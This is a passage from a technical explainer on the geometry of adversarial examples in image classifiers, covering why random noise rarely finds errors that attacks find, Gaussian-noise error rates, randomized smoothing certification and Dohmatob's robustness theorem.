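Fawzi and colleagues tested the formula on four networks. LeNet is a small early image network, and VGG-F and VGG-19 are larger networks trained on ImageNet. For 1,000 images per network, they searched for the shortest perturbation that changed the network's classification, first in all dimensions and then in a random subset of directions. The table gives the average ratio between the two lengths.

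| Share of dimensions searched (m/d) | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/36 | 1/64 | 1/100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted ratio, √(d/m) | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 |
| LeNet, MNIST | 2.0 | 4.0 | 6.2 | 8.1 | 10.5 |
| LeNet, CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.5 | 11.0 |
| VGG-F, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.2 | 8.2 | 10.4 |
| VGG-19, ImageNet | 2.0 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 8.2 | 10.4 |

The agreement is close, though the ratio varies between images. When the attacker was limited to 1/100 of the dimensions, the ratio's standard deviation was 3.4 on MNIST, where that left only about eight directions, and 0.6 to 0.8 on ImageNet. Both lengths come from approximate searches, so the ratio would be wrong if the search missed the minimum by more for one length than for the other.

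These results suggest that the boundaries are nearly flat close to real images, but they do not prove that the curvature condition holds. Computing R for a large network is too difficult, so Fawzi and colleagues plotted two-dimensional slices through the boundaries. The boundaries were almost straight in these slices except at corners between classes, but they could still bend in other directions. The table also covers only values of m well above 1, the case of pure random noise. For m = 1 on CIFAR-10, the condition would require a radius of more than 15,000r, so the theorem offers little assurance there.

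### Random noise at several times the adversarial size

In *How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers*, Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2023) split CIFAR-10 into 45 two-class problems, such as airplane against cat, and trained a small network on each. For every image that a network classified correctly, they followed the gradient in a straight line and recorded the shortest distance at which the label changed. If this attack worked, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations on the image, each no larger than a fixed multiple of that distance.

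At five times the adversarial size, typically fewer than 5% of these images changed label under any of the 2,000 random perturbations. Across a representative set of the two-class problems, the median share of test images that changed label was 0.17% at twice the adversarial size, 2.57% at five times and 40.57% at ten times. In one example, an adversarial perturbation of length 1.94 made the network mistake a cat for an airplane. Random perturbations of length 19.41 changed a typical pixel value by about a third of its full range, but only 83 of 2,000 caused the same mistake.

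The results on other datasets were similar, with some variation. At five times the adversarial size, the median was 5.1% for German traffic signs and 13.35% for Fashion-MNIST (small grey images of clothing). Even at ten times the adversarial size, random noise changed the label of only 2.5% and 1.4% of images for two standard ImageNet networks. The √d rule predicts greater tolerance for ImageNet because its images have far more pixel values, but the networks and tasks also differ.

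### Why testing with noise misses the weakness

To explain these results, Sutton and colleagues calculated how often noise crosses a flat boundary. If the boundary is at distance r and the experimenter samples evenly from a ball of radius L around the image, the probability that a sample falls on the other side is at most

½ (1 − r²/L²)^(d/2).

When the noise is five times the size of the adversarial perturbation, r²/L² is 0.04. The probability of an error is then at most about 1 in 18 million for an MNIST image and below 1 in 10²⁷ for a CIFAR-10 image. An experimenter who tried a few thousand noisy copies would see no errors and might conclude that the classifier was safe at that distance, even though an error existed at a fifth of that distance.

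The measured failure rates are much higher than this bound allows. At ten times the adversarial size on CIFAR-10, the bound is about 1 in 10 million for each perturbation. With 2,000 attempts per image, noise should have fooled at most about 0.02% of images, but it fooled about 40%. This is probably partly because the attack tried only one direction per image and so overestimated r. Boundaries that curve towards the image would also raise the failure rate. The experiment therefore confirms that random noise is much less effective than an attack, but it does not confirm the exact formula.

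The calculation concerns a single image, so Sutton and colleagues also built a model of two classes. Each class fills a ball of radius 1 in d dimensions, and the centres of the balls are a short distance apart. The classifier is a flat boundary halfway between the centres. In two or three dimensions it would do badly, because the balls overlap almost completely.

The classifier does well in high dimensions because nearly all of a ball's volume lies close to any flat slice through its centre. Suppose each ball has radius 1 in d = 3,072 dimensions, and its centre is 0.05 from the boundary. A random point in the ball is typically about 1/√d ≈ 0.018 from the centre, measured in the direction of the boundary. Most points therefore stay on the correct side, and if they are spread evenly through each ball, the accuracy is at least 98.9%.

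The same concentration makes the points easy to attack. At least 98.9% of them lie within 0.1 of the boundary, so a perturbation of that length can change their labels. A random perturbation of length 0.25, five times the typical distance to the boundary, moves a point towards or away from the boundary by only about 0.25/√3072 = 0.0045, which is usually far too little to cross it. Sutton and colleagues also proved versions of these results for other data distributions and for boundaries with limited curvature.

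The model requires a gap between typical points and the boundary. In a variation without this gap, each class fills half a ball and the flat faces touch along the boundary. Typical points then lie only about 1/√d from the boundary, and a random perturbation changes that distance by a similar amount. The error rate under noise no longer falls to zero as d grows, so testing with random noise would reveal the nearby errors. The gap therefore protects against noise, but it also makes tests with noise miss these errors.

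### Why training with noise does little

Training on noisy images is inefficient for the same reason. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that zero-mean noise does not change a linear classifier's total on average, so most noisy copies of an image are no harder to classify than the original.

Goodfellow et al. (2015) trained MNIST networks with random noise and then attacked them with the fast gradient sign method. The error rate was 86.2% when the noise changed each pixel by exactly 0.25 in a random direction and 90.4% when the amount also varied, up to 0.25. Without noise, it was 89.4%. Adversarial training reduced it to 17.9%. That result used a larger network and a single-step attack, so it probably overstates robustness to stronger attacks, but the difference from training with noise is still large.

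Sutton and colleagues found much the same on CIFAR-10. They trained models to tell automobiles from birds. Without noise in training, the gradient attack worked on 86% of correctly classified test images. With random changes of up to 0.1 per value, it worked on 95%. Raising the limit to 0.5 increased this to 98% and reduced ordinary accuracy from 96.7% to 92.1%.

### Larger images are not easier to attack

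The factor of √d is the size of the random noise relative to the adversarial perturbation of the same image. It does not explain why the adversarial perturbation is small compared with the image or with the differences between classes.

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, objected to the argument that small changes add up. Adding pixels increases the effect of an aligned perturbation, but it also increases the total that the classifier computes for the original image. If the weights and pixel values keep the same distribution, both grow in proportion to the number of pixels, so the perturbation's effect relative to that total stays the same.

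Tanay and Griffin tested this by enlarging MNIST 3s and 7s from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which multiplied the number of pixels, d, by 51. They added a little noise to both sets and trained a linear classifier on each. Both classifiers had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of test digits took perturbations of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The length grew almost in proportion to the side of the image, as did the distances between images. Spread evenly over the pixels, the perturbations come to 0.16 and 0.155 per pixel, and they looked equally strong.

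Enlarging the images makes a linear classifier more tolerant of random noise. Gaussian noise has a length of about σ√d, so noise of length r√d has a standard deviation of about r in each pixel. When the side of the image grows sevenfold, r does too, and the classifier tolerates seven times as much independent noise per pixel because the noise averages out over more pixels. The adversarial change per pixel stays the same, so high dimension explains why random noise has so little effect but not why adversarial perturbations are so small.

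Tanay and Griffin also constructed a task in which a linear classifier has no small adversarial perturbations. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half contains random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. The classifier learns to ignore the left half. To reach its boundary, an attacker must turn the whole right half grey. This change is easy to see and has length √(5,000 × 0.25) ≈ 35. Random noise would still have to be about √10,000 = 100 times longer to reach the boundary, so the √d rule holds even though the classifier is robust.

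The 2015 analysis by Fawzi and colleagues implies that if a linear classifier makes no errors on two equally common classes, the average distance from the images to its boundary is at most half the distance between the two class averages. In the black-and-white task that limit is 35, and the classifier reaches it. Images within real classes vary so much that the class averages look alike. For the 4s and 5s, half the distance between the averages was 0.14, about a fifth of the average distance from a digit to the nearest digit in the other class. For airplanes and automobiles, it was 0.06.

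A boundary can lie closer to the images than the linear limit, for example if it tilts along directions in which the images hardly vary, and a curved boundary can lie farther away. For the most flexible support vector machine that Fawzi and colleagues tested, the average distance to the boundary was 0.32 on the digits, more than twice the linear limit, but only 0.06 on the photographs.

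## Predicting the nearest error from the error rate in Gaussian noise

A classifier's error rate in random noise can be used to estimate the distance to the nearest error, even though the noise rarely hits that error. Ford and colleagues derived the estimate for a flat boundary and compared it with the results of attacks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet networks. They concluded that adversarial perturbations are about as small as one should expect given how often the classifiers make mistakes in noise.

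### The half-space formula

Suppose the decision boundary near an image is flat and lies at distance r from the image. The points beyond the boundary form a half-space, which is the error set if the noise never changes the true label.

Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel value also has standard deviation σ along the normal, whichever way the normal points. A noisy copy is an error when its component along the normal exceeds r. The error rate in noise, μ, is therefore

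μ = Φ(−r/σ),

where Φ(t) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below t. Solving for r gives the fooling distance:

r = −σΦ⁻¹(μ).

The inverse function Φ⁻¹ converts a probability back into a number of standard deviations. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because 1% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.33 standard deviations below its mean.

In Ford and colleagues' example, a linear classifier makes errors on 1% of noisy copies at σ = 0.1, so the nearest error is at distance 0.1 × 2.33 = 0.23. This distance is the same in any number of dimensions, but the typical length of the noise grows with dimension. In three dimensions, the noise has length 0.17, which is less than the distance to the error. On CIFAR-10, it has length 5.54, about 24 times that distance.

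The distance grows very slowly as the error rate falls. The table applies the formula at σ = 0.1.

| Error rate in noise (μ) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distance to the nearest error | 0.13 | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.48 | 0.79 |

Doubling the distance to the nearest error from 0.23 to 0.47 requires cutting the error rate from 1% to less than 2 in a million. Ford and colleagues also searched for changes of a given length that altered an ImageNet photograph's appearance the most, as measured by the SSIM score. Changes shorter than 5 were still almost invisible. A classifier with a flat boundary could withstand all changes of that length only if its error rate were below 1 in 10¹⁵ even in very heavy noise (σ = 0.6).

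### Attacks on trained networks

Ford and colleagues tested the formula on five networks. Two were the ordinary and adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. The researchers trained a third CIFAR-10 network on noisy images, with σ drawn at random between 0 and 0.4. For ImageNet, they used two versions of the Inception v3 network, one trained on clean images and the other on noisy ones.

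For each test image, the standard deviation of the noise was set so that the network mislabelled 1% of noisy copies. PGD was then used to search for the error nearest to the clean image. If the decision boundary is flat, the distance from the clean image to that error should be 2.33 times the standard deviation.

Most of the results lay close to that line. But each plotted point showed the medians for 50 images, so the agreement is closer than it would be for single images. The search also stopped at distance 1.

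The formula can be well off for an individual image. At σ = 0.04, the network labelled 0.21% of noisy copies of one CIFAR-10 image as a frog. PGD found a frog error at distance 0.159, while Ford and colleagues give the predicted distance as 0.081. Their formula gives 0.115 for an error rate of 0.21% and 0.081 for one of 2.1%, so one of the printed figures is probably a mistake. The error was farther away than predicted in either case, by a factor of 1.4 if the printed error rate is correct or 2 if the printed distance is correct.

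The other image was an ImageNet photograph of a panda. At σ = 0.08, the network labelled 0.1% of noisy copies as a miniature poodle, which gives a predicted distance of 0.246. PGD found a poodle error at 0.189. When any wrong label was allowed, it found a much closer error at 0.024, which the network labelled as an indri, a kind of lemur. A flat boundary at that distance would put 38% of noisy copies on the indri side. Unless the network labels about that many noisy copies as indris, the boundary there is far from flat.

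Ford and colleagues also plotted two-dimensional slices through a clean image, an error from random noise and an error from PGD. In many slices, both errors lay in the same region, which had an almost straight edge. Other slices were more complicated, and some random errors belonged to a different class from the PGD error.

Another check of the geometry averaged many random errors around one CIFAR-10 image. If the errors all lie beyond the same flat boundary, their components parallel to the boundary cancel, but their components perpendicular to it do not. The average should therefore be an error much closer to the image. At σ = 0.05, a typical noisy copy is 2.8 from the clean image. The average was 0.33 away, and the network still mislabelled it. PGD found an error at a distance of 0.12. The error rate in this noise was about 1.7%, for which the formula predicts a distance of 0.11.

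### Adversarial training and the MNIST exception

The adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network departed most from the line. Its nearest known errors were farther away than its error rate in noise predicted. Adversarial training and training on noise both increased the fooling distance and the tolerated noise level, but adversarial training had more effect on the distance and training on noise had more on the noise level.

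The gap may arise because adversarial training leaves an image with several boundaries at similar distances. Suppose an image has nine flat boundaries, one for each wrong class, all at distance r and in different directions. Noise can cross any of them, so if the overall error rate is 1%, each boundary accounts for about 0.11%. At σ = 0.1, r is then 0.31, compared with 0.23 for a single boundary. PGD may also miss more errors on this network than on the others, which would make the gap look larger than it is.

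MNIST is a clearer exception. Ford and colleagues compared an ordinary MNIST network with the adversarially trained one from *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. In Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3, the ordinary network classified 96.9% of digits correctly and the adversarially trained one 78.2%. When the noise instead turned random pixels black, their accuracies were 81.4% and 27.5%, respectively.

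For an image with the average error rate, the half-space formula predicts that the nearest error is at an ℓ2 distance of 0.56 for the ordinary network and 0.23 for the adversarially trained one. The second figure cannot be right for most images, because the adversarially trained network usually withstands changes of up to 0.3 in every pixel, and a perturbation of ℓ2 length 0.23 cannot change any pixel by more than 0.23.

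The formula fails because this network thresholds its input, which removes changes of up to 0.3 in black or white pixels. Gaussian noise with σ = 0.3 can change a pixel by more than that, and it pushes about 5% of these pixels across a threshold of 0.5, or about 37 in each digit.

### A bound that holds for any error set

The half-space formula only approximates the fooling distance for the clean image, and its estimate can be too low or too high. Suppose a CIFAR-10 classifier is right everywhere within 5.71 of an image and wrong everywhere beyond. Noise with σ = 0.1 has a typical length of 5.54 and exceeds 5.71 about 1% of the time, so the error rate is about 1%. The formula then predicts a fooling distance of 0.23, but the actual distance is 5.71. The estimate would be too high if a tiny pocket of errors lay right beside the image, because the pocket would reduce the fooling distance almost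 to zero without noticeably changing the error rate in noise.

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality gives a strict bound, but it applies to the noisy copies of the image. Let μ be the share of noisy copies in the error set, and suppose it is below one half. The share of noisy copies within distance ε of an error is then at least

Φ(Φ⁻¹(μ) + ε/σ).

The median distance from a noisy copy of an image to the nearest error is at most −σΦ⁻¹(μ), where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, μ is the error rate in that noise, and Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. This is the same expression as in the half-space formula, but the bound holds for any classifier, whatever the shape of its boundary. With a 1% error rate at σ = 0.1, at least half of all noisy copies lie within 0.23 of an error, and at least 99% lie within 0.47.

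Among all error sets with the same probability, a half-space gives the largest median distance to the nearest error. Splitting up the errors or curving their boundary can never raise the median above this value. For example, consider noise in one dimension with σ = 1. If the errors are the top 1% of values, they begin at 2.33, and the median distance to them is also 2.33. If the errors are the top 0.5% and the bottom 0.5%, they begin farther out, at 2.58 on each side, but values below zero are now closer to the errors at the bottom, and the median distance falls to 1.90.

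The inequality also holds for the CIFAR-10 classifier that is wrong at distances beyond 5.71 from the clean image. The clean image is far from any error, but a typical noisy copy, at a distance of 5.54, is only about 0.17 from one, which is within the limit of 0.23.

Ford and colleagues compared their five networks with this limit. They made 1,000 noisy copies of each test image, attacked every copy with PGD, and took the median distance to the errors they found. The medians were close to the limit for all five networks. The true distances may be somewhat lower, since PGD can miss the nearest error.

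For these networks, errors can lie much farther from noisy images only if the error rate in noise falls. Adversarial training on CIFAR-10 increased the distances mainly by lowering that rate. *Adversarial Spheres* (2018) reports a similar pattern for an artificial task in which the data lie on a sphere. At a given error rate, the error set that keeps the average point farthest from an error is a cap, the part of the sphere cut off by a flat slice. Three networks with very different designs came close to this optimum.

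The error rate in noise is hard to reduce, even by training on noise. Ford and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network with noise of σ = 0.15. It correctly classified 99.9% of noisy training images but only 77.5% of noisy test images. For another network, trained and tested at σ = 0.1, about 40% of test images had an error rate of at least 1 in 1,000. By the half-space formula, the nearest error to each of those images is at most 0.31 away.

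Because robustness to Gaussian noise is linked to robustness to adversarial perturbations, measuring accuracy in noise is also a quick way to check a proposed defence. Ford and colleagues tested several published ImageNet defences, including JPEG compression and random resizing, which other researchers had already shown to hide gradients without removing errors. None of these defences improved accuracy in Gaussian noise. However, the check can wrongly reject a defence that works. The adversarially trained MNIST network would fail it, although it is robust to small ℓ∞ changes.

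### Turning accuracy in noise into a guarantee

Accuracy in noise can also guarantee a minimum fooling distance, but for a modified classifier. In randomized smoothing, the modified classifier runs the original network on many noisy copies of an image and returns the most common label. Earlier researchers proposed this method with weaker guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the best guarantee possible from the results of the vote alone.

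Suppose the network gives the winning label to a share p of noisy copies, with p above one half. The vote cannot change under any perturbation with an ℓ2 length below

R = σΦ⁻¹(p).

If an attacker moves the image by a distance s, all its noisy copies also move by s, and some may cross into a region with another label. The most copies cross when the boundary of that region is flat and perpendicular to the movement. Since a share p of the original copies was on the correct side, this boundary must be at distance R from the original image. After the movement, the boundary is R − s away, and the share of copies still on the correct side is Φ((R − s)/σ), which stays above one half as long as s is less than R.

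The radius is given by the same half-space formula, with the error rate written as 1 − p. The formula assumes a flat boundary, which may be wrong for the original network. A flat boundary is the worst case for the vote, so any other shape gives a radius at least as large. If the original network is linear, the radius equals its exact distance to the boundary.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimated it from 100,000 noisy copies of an image. Suppose the network gives 99,000 of them the same label at σ = 0.25. We can then be 99.9% confident that p is at least about 0.989, which gives a guaranteed radius of 0.25 × 2.29 = 0.57. On a 224 × 224 image, the noise has a length of about 97, roughly 170 times that radius.

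The number of copies also limits the radius. Even if all 100,000 copies had the same label, the confidence limit for p would be about 0.99993 and the radius would be 0.95. A larger radius requires either more copies, which increase it very slowly, or more noise, which makes the images harder to classify.

The guarantee covers only the vote. The original network still has all its nearby errors, which an attacker can find. The guarantee also ensures only that the vote's answer stays the same, and that answer may be wrong. Cohen and colleagues therefore report certified accuracy, the share of test images for which the vote is correct and guaranteed not to change within a given radius. They trained the original network on noisy images because a network trained only on clean ones usually does badly in heavy noise.

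The method is also slow. Certifying one ImageNet image took 110 seconds on 2019 hardware. Predicting without a guarantee needed only 100 copies and took 0.15 seconds.

R does not depend on the number of pixels, so a fixed radius becomes a weaker guarantee as images get larger. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images can tolerate more noise per pixel before their content disappears. σ can therefore be larger for these images, and the radius grows with it.

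### How much researchers can now certify

Later work raised certified accuracy mainly by removing the noise before classification. In *Dual Randomized Smoothing*, Sun, Mao and Vechev (2025) tested one such method, which passes each noisy copy through a diffusion model (a network trained to remove noise) and then an ordinary classifier. They also proposed a way to choose σ separately for each image. The table gives certified accuracy on ImageNet. Its first two rows use the best fixed σ for each radius.

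| ℓ2 radius | 0.5 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues, fixed σ | 49% | 37% | 19% |
| Diffusion model, fixed σ | 64.4% | 52.4% | 24.0% |
| Sun and colleagues, σ chosen for each image | 60.6% | 48.0% | 17.0% |

No single value of σ works well at every radius, which is why it is varied. On CIFAR-10, the diffusion method with σ = 0.25 certified 57.0% of images at radius 0.5 but none at radius 1. With σ = 1, it certified 19.3% at radius 1 but only 32.2% at radius 0.5.

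Sun and colleagues use one smoothed network to choose σ and another to classify the image. An attacker could try to change either result, so the certified radius is the smaller of the two networks' radii. On CIFAR-10, this method certified 45.3% of images at radius 0.5 and 3.1% at radius 2.5. A fixed σ picked for a single radius often does better at that radius, as the ImageNet figures show, but the user must know in advance which radius matters.

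Some networks can guarantee, without using noise, that small perturbations won't change the label. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026) reviews designs that limit how fast the network's scores can change as the image changes. If the gap between the top two scores is 1 and can shrink by at most 2 per unit of distance, no perturbation shorter than 0.5 can change the label. The network needs to process the image only once, and the guarantee holds with certainty rather than 99.9% confidence.

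The drawback is a smaller certified radius or lower accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the network in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (2025) had an accuracy of 81.6% on unperturbed images. Its certified accuracy was 70.6% at radius 0.14, 57.2% at 0.28 and 42.5% at 0.42. The diffusion method had a certified accuracy of 57.0% at radius 0.5, close to this network's at 0.28.

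ImageNet has been the main weakness of these designs. *LipNeXt* (2026) scaled them up to more than a billion parameters and improved on earlier results by 8% at radius 1 and 3% at radius 0.14.

All these radii are small compared with changes that people can ignore. With a radius of 1, an attacker can change one pixel value across its full range, or every value in a 224 × 224 image by 0.0026, which is less than one step in an 8-bit file.

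### How often ordinary noise causes errors

Small adversarial perturbations matter less if nobody is attacking the classifier and random noise almost never causes errors. *Probabilistic Adversarial Training* (2026) measures the effect of random noise with probabilistic robustness, the probability that a random perturbation of an image does not fool the classifier.

Lyu, Huang and Liang (2015), in *A Unified Gradient Regularization Family for Adversarial Examples*, estimated how often such errors occur on MNIST. They trained three linear classifiers and searched along the gradient for the smallest perturbation that changed each correct prediction. For the least robust classifier, the average size of this perturbation was 0.27.

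They then added Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01, which they chose as the largest value that was still hard to see. This is about nine times the standard deviation of rounding error. The noise raised the error rate of the least robust classifier by 0.07 percentage points, or 7 digits in 10,000. The error rates of the other two classifiers each rose by 0.01 points. Without noise, the three classifiers got between 6% and 9% of the digits wrong.

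Gaussian noise with σ = 0.01 has a typical length of 0.28 on MNIST, almost the same as the average length of an adversarial perturbation. An adversarial perturbation of that length would fool the least robust classifier on roughly half of the digits it gets right, while random noise of the same length fooled it on fewer than 1 in 1,000.

Lyu and colleagues also predicted the increase from the fooling distances, and got 0.04 points for the least robust classifier and 0.02 and 0.01 for the others. Nearly all the new errors come from the few digits within about 0.02 of the boundary, so the average distance is no use for this calculation. A digit at distance 0.27 is 27 standard deviations from the boundary, and noise would essentially never push it across.

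The number of digits at each distance rose roughly linearly from zero, and Lyu and colleagues based their prediction on this pattern. If the density of digits at distance a is c × a, Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ adds an error rate of cσ²/4. Halving σ therefore cuts the extra errors to a quarter. Applying this formula to rounding error alone gives about 5 extra errors per million digits for the least robust classifier.

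The predictions were less accurate in heavy noise. At σ = 0.3, the predicted total error rate for the least robust classifier was 25%, but the measured rate was 40%. One likely reason is that the predictions included only the nearest boundary for each digit, while heavy noise can also push a digit across the boundaries with other classes.

Lyu and colleagues concluded that warnings about adversarial examples were somewhat overcautious, because such errors should be rare in practice. Their conclusion is reasonable for these classifiers if the only threat is faint, independent noise in each pixel. It does not hold against an attacker, who can search for the errors directly, and it may not hold for other kinds of accidental change.

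Ford and colleagues, for example, tested an ordinary ImageNet network and one trained on noise. They added Gaussian noise to clean images at five strengths. Averaged over the five, the ordinary network classified 40.3% of the noisy images correctly, and the noise-trained network 67.5%. On a public version of the noisy images, stored as JPEG files, the ordinary network's accuracy fell only to 36.6%, but the noise-trained network's fell to 40.3%. At the strongest noise level, the noise-trained network's accuracy fell from 57% to 10%. People can hardly see the difference between the two versions, and nobody had chosen the compression errors to fool the network.

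## The theorem that fooling starts near the natural noise level

The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality limits how far the noisy copies of one image can lie from an error. Dohmatob's *Generalized No Free Lunch Theorem for Adversarial Robustness* (2019) proved a similar limit for all the images of a class, with no noise added. If the images of class k vary regularly enough, any classifier that mislabels some of them has errors within a few σ_k of nearly all the others, where σ_k is the natural noise level of the class.

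The theorem holds for ℓ2 perturbations, but its corollary for the ℓ∞ norm, which most papers use to limit perturbation size, is false for some classifiers.

### The critical value

Let err be the share of class k's images that the classifier mislabels when nobody perturbs them. The theorem uses a critical value,

ε* = σ_k √(2 ln(1/err)).

If the attacker's budget ε is at least ε*, the robust accuracy on class k is at most

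exp(−(ε − ε*)² / (2σ_k²)).

This limit falls as fast as the tail of a Gaussian distribution. At the critical value itself it equals 1, which gives no information.

With an error rate of 1%, ln(1/err) is 4.61 and the critical value is 3.03σ_k. Robust accuracy is then at most 50% at a budget of 4.21σ_k and at most 1% at 6.07σ_k. At twice the critical value, robust accuracy cannot exceed the original error rate.

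The table gives budgets in multiples of σ_k. Its last row applies the Gaussian isoperimetric inequality to an exactly Gaussian class. The limits in that row are tighter than the theorem's because the theorem also has to cover many other distributions.

| Error rate in the class (err) | 10% | 1% | 0.1% | 1 in 10⁶ | 1 in 10¹⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critical value | 2.15 | 3.03 | 3.72 | 5.26 | 8.31 |
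| Robust accuracy at most 1% by | 5.18 | 6.07 | 6.75 | 8.29 | 11.35 |
| The same for a Gaussian class | 3.61 | 4.65 | 5.42 | 7.08 | 10.27 |

The critical value rises very slowly as accuracy improves. Doubling it from 3.03σ_k to 6.07σ_k requires reducing the error rate from 1 in 100 to 1 in 100 million.

Dohmatob describes the perturbations that fool a classifier as "slightly greater than the natural noise level". They are three to six times σ_k, but σ_k measures the spread in only one direction. If a class has standard deviation σ_k in each of 784 directions, a typical image lies 28σ_k from the class average. A perturbation of 6.07σ_k is about a fifth of that distance.

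The theorem gives only an upper limit on robustness, and a classifier can be much more fragile. Suppose a Gaussian class has a standard deviation of 0.5 in one direction and 0.05 in all the others, so σ_k is 0.5. At a 1% error rate, the critical value is 1.52, but if the classifier's boundary cuts across one of the narrow directions, its errors are only 2.33 × 0.05 = 0.12 from a typical image.

### What the T2 inequality requires

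The condition on the images is Talagrand's T2 inequality, which concerns biased selection of images from a class, such as keeping only the ones a classifier gets wrong. Let μ be the original distribution of the class and ν the distribution after selection.

The relative entropy, KL(ν‖μ), measures how unusual the selection is. It is the average, over the selected images, of the logarithm of the factor by which selection raised each image's probability. Keeping 1% of the images makes each kept image 100 times as probable, so the relative entropy is ln 100 ≈ 4.61.

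The Wasserstein distance, W₂(ν, μ), measures how far the images would have to move. Imagine shifting the images of the whole class until their distribution matches the selected one. W₂ is the smallest root-mean-square distance that achieves this. The T2 inequality with constant σ_k² requires

W₂(ν, μ) ≤ σ_k √(2 KL(ν‖μ))

for every possible selection. In such a class, a selection can lie far from the rest only if it is also very improbable.

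For a Gaussian class with standard deviation σ in every direction, the smallest possible σ_k is σ. Shifting the distribution by a distance a gives W₂ = a and a relative entropy of a²/(2σ²), which makes the two sides of the inequality equal. If the standard deviation differs between directions, σ_k is the largest standard deviation.

Many other smooth distributions with a single peak satisfy T2. Dohmatob also allows some unevenness, but it makes σ_k larger. If the unevenness changes the density by up to a factor of 10 between places, his formula multiplies σ_k by up to 10. A class with two peaks and a deep valley between them can therefore have a very large σ_k.

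If a class has two separate clusters with no probability between them, no finite σ_k satisfies the inequality. Suppose half the class lies in each cluster and the clusters are at least a distance of 1 apart. Shifting a share δ of the probability from one cluster to the other moves the distribution a W₂ distance of at least √δ, but the relative entropy is only about 2δ². The inequality then requires σ_k to be at least 1/(2√δ), which is 5 for δ = 1% and 50 for δ = 0.01%. This bound grows without limit as δ shrinks.

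The theorem's conclusion can also fail for such a class. For example, 1% of the 7s in a dataset might have a bar through the stem and all lie at a distance of at least 3 from the other 7s. A classifier that mislabels only the barred 7s would have a 1% error rate, yet it could withstand every perturbation shorter than 3 on the remaining 99%.

Rounding leaves gaps between image files too, so strictly speaking no varied collection of files satisfies T2. If the files are rounded versions of images that do satisfy it, the limit on the fooling distance grows only slightly. Rounding moves the original image and the nearest error by at most √d/510 each, so the limit grows by at most √d/255, which is 0.11 on MNIST and 0.22 on CIFAR-10.

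### The proof

The proof is in the paper's preprint, Dohmatob's *Limitations of Adversarial Robustness* (2019), and uses only the T2 inequality and the triangle inequality.

Let B be the set of inputs to which the classifier gives a label other than k. For images of class k, B is the error set, and an image falls in it with probability err. The ε-neighbourhood of B contains every input within distance ε of B, so it includes all the images of class k that an attacker with budget ε can turn into errors. The images of class k outside this neighbourhood are robust, and their share of the class is the robust accuracy, acc_ε.

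The distribution of the images in B has relative entropy ln(1/err) with respect to the full class. By T2, its distance from the full class is therefore at most σ_k √(2 ln(1/err)), which is the critical value. Similarly, the distribution of the robust images lies within σ_k √(2 ln(1/acc_ε)) of the full class.

Every robust image is more than ε from every image in B, so the distance between these two distributions is at least ε. By the triangle inequality, it is also no more than the sum of their distances from the full class:

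ε ≤ σ_k √(2 ln(1/err)) + σ_k √(2 ln(1/acc_ε)).

Solving this for acc_ε gives the theorem. Marton's blowup lemma is the general result that the neighbourhood of any set grows this quickly under T2. The factor of two in the worked example comes from applying the inequality twice. If 1% of the images are errors and another 1% are robust, each group can be at most 3.03σ_k from the whole class, so the two groups can be at most 6.07σ_k apart.

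Dohmatob measures distances along the surface on which the images of the class lie. A straight line between two images is never longer than a path along the surface, so the limit also holds for ordinary ℓ2 distances.

The proof does not depend on the shape of B, and Dohmatob notes that it also covers targeted attacks, which aim for one particular wrong label. In that case B contains only the inputs to which the classifier gives the target label. If it gives that label to 1 in 10,000 images of class k, the critical value is 4.29σ_k.

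The theorem also sets an upper limit on the average distance from an image of the class to the nearest error. The proof leads to a limit of σ_k(√(2 ln(1/err)) + √(π/2)), or 4.29σ_k at a 1% error rate. The printed theorem omits the 2 under the first root, which lowers the limit to 3.40σ_k. The printed version fails for a Gaussian class with a flat boundary and an error rate of 1 in a billion, where the average distance is 6.00σ_k but the printed formula gives a limit of 5.81σ_k.

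### Classifiers and classes that escape the limit

If err is zero, ln(1/err) is infinite, and so is the critical value, so the theorem gives no limit. Dohmatob's talk *Limits on Robustness to Adversarial Examples* (2019) lists this failure for perfect classifiers as a weakness of the approach. A perfect classifier might still not be robust, because its boundary could pass very close to most images.

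Nobody can establish an error rate of zero from a test set. If a classifier makes no mistakes on 1,000 test images of a class, its true error rate could still be about 0.3%, which would put the critical value at 3.41σ_k. Label noise also makes a perfect classifier impossible.

The limit applies to each class separately, so the overall error rate can be misleading. Suppose a dataset has ten equally common classes and a classifier misclassifies 1% of all images, all of them from the same class. That class has an error rate of 10% and a critical value of 2.15σ_k. The theorem puts no limit on the other nine classes, so the overall robust accuracy could still be 90%.

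### The error in the ℓ∞ corollary

Dohmatob also derived limits for other norms. For ℓ∞ perturbations, the critical value is divided by √d, and the limit on robust accuracy falls √d times as fast beyond it. With 784 pixels and a 1% error rate, the critical value would be 3.03σ_k/28 = 0.108σ_k, and robust accuracy would be at most 1% by 0.217σ_k.

A simple classifier breaks this limit on a class whose 784 pixel values are independent Gaussian numbers with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. (These values can fall outside the range from 0 to 1, but rescaling them would rescale all the distances too.) The class satisfies T2 with σ_k = 1. The classifier uses only the first pixel and mislabels an image if that pixel's value exceeds 2.326, which happens for 1% of images.

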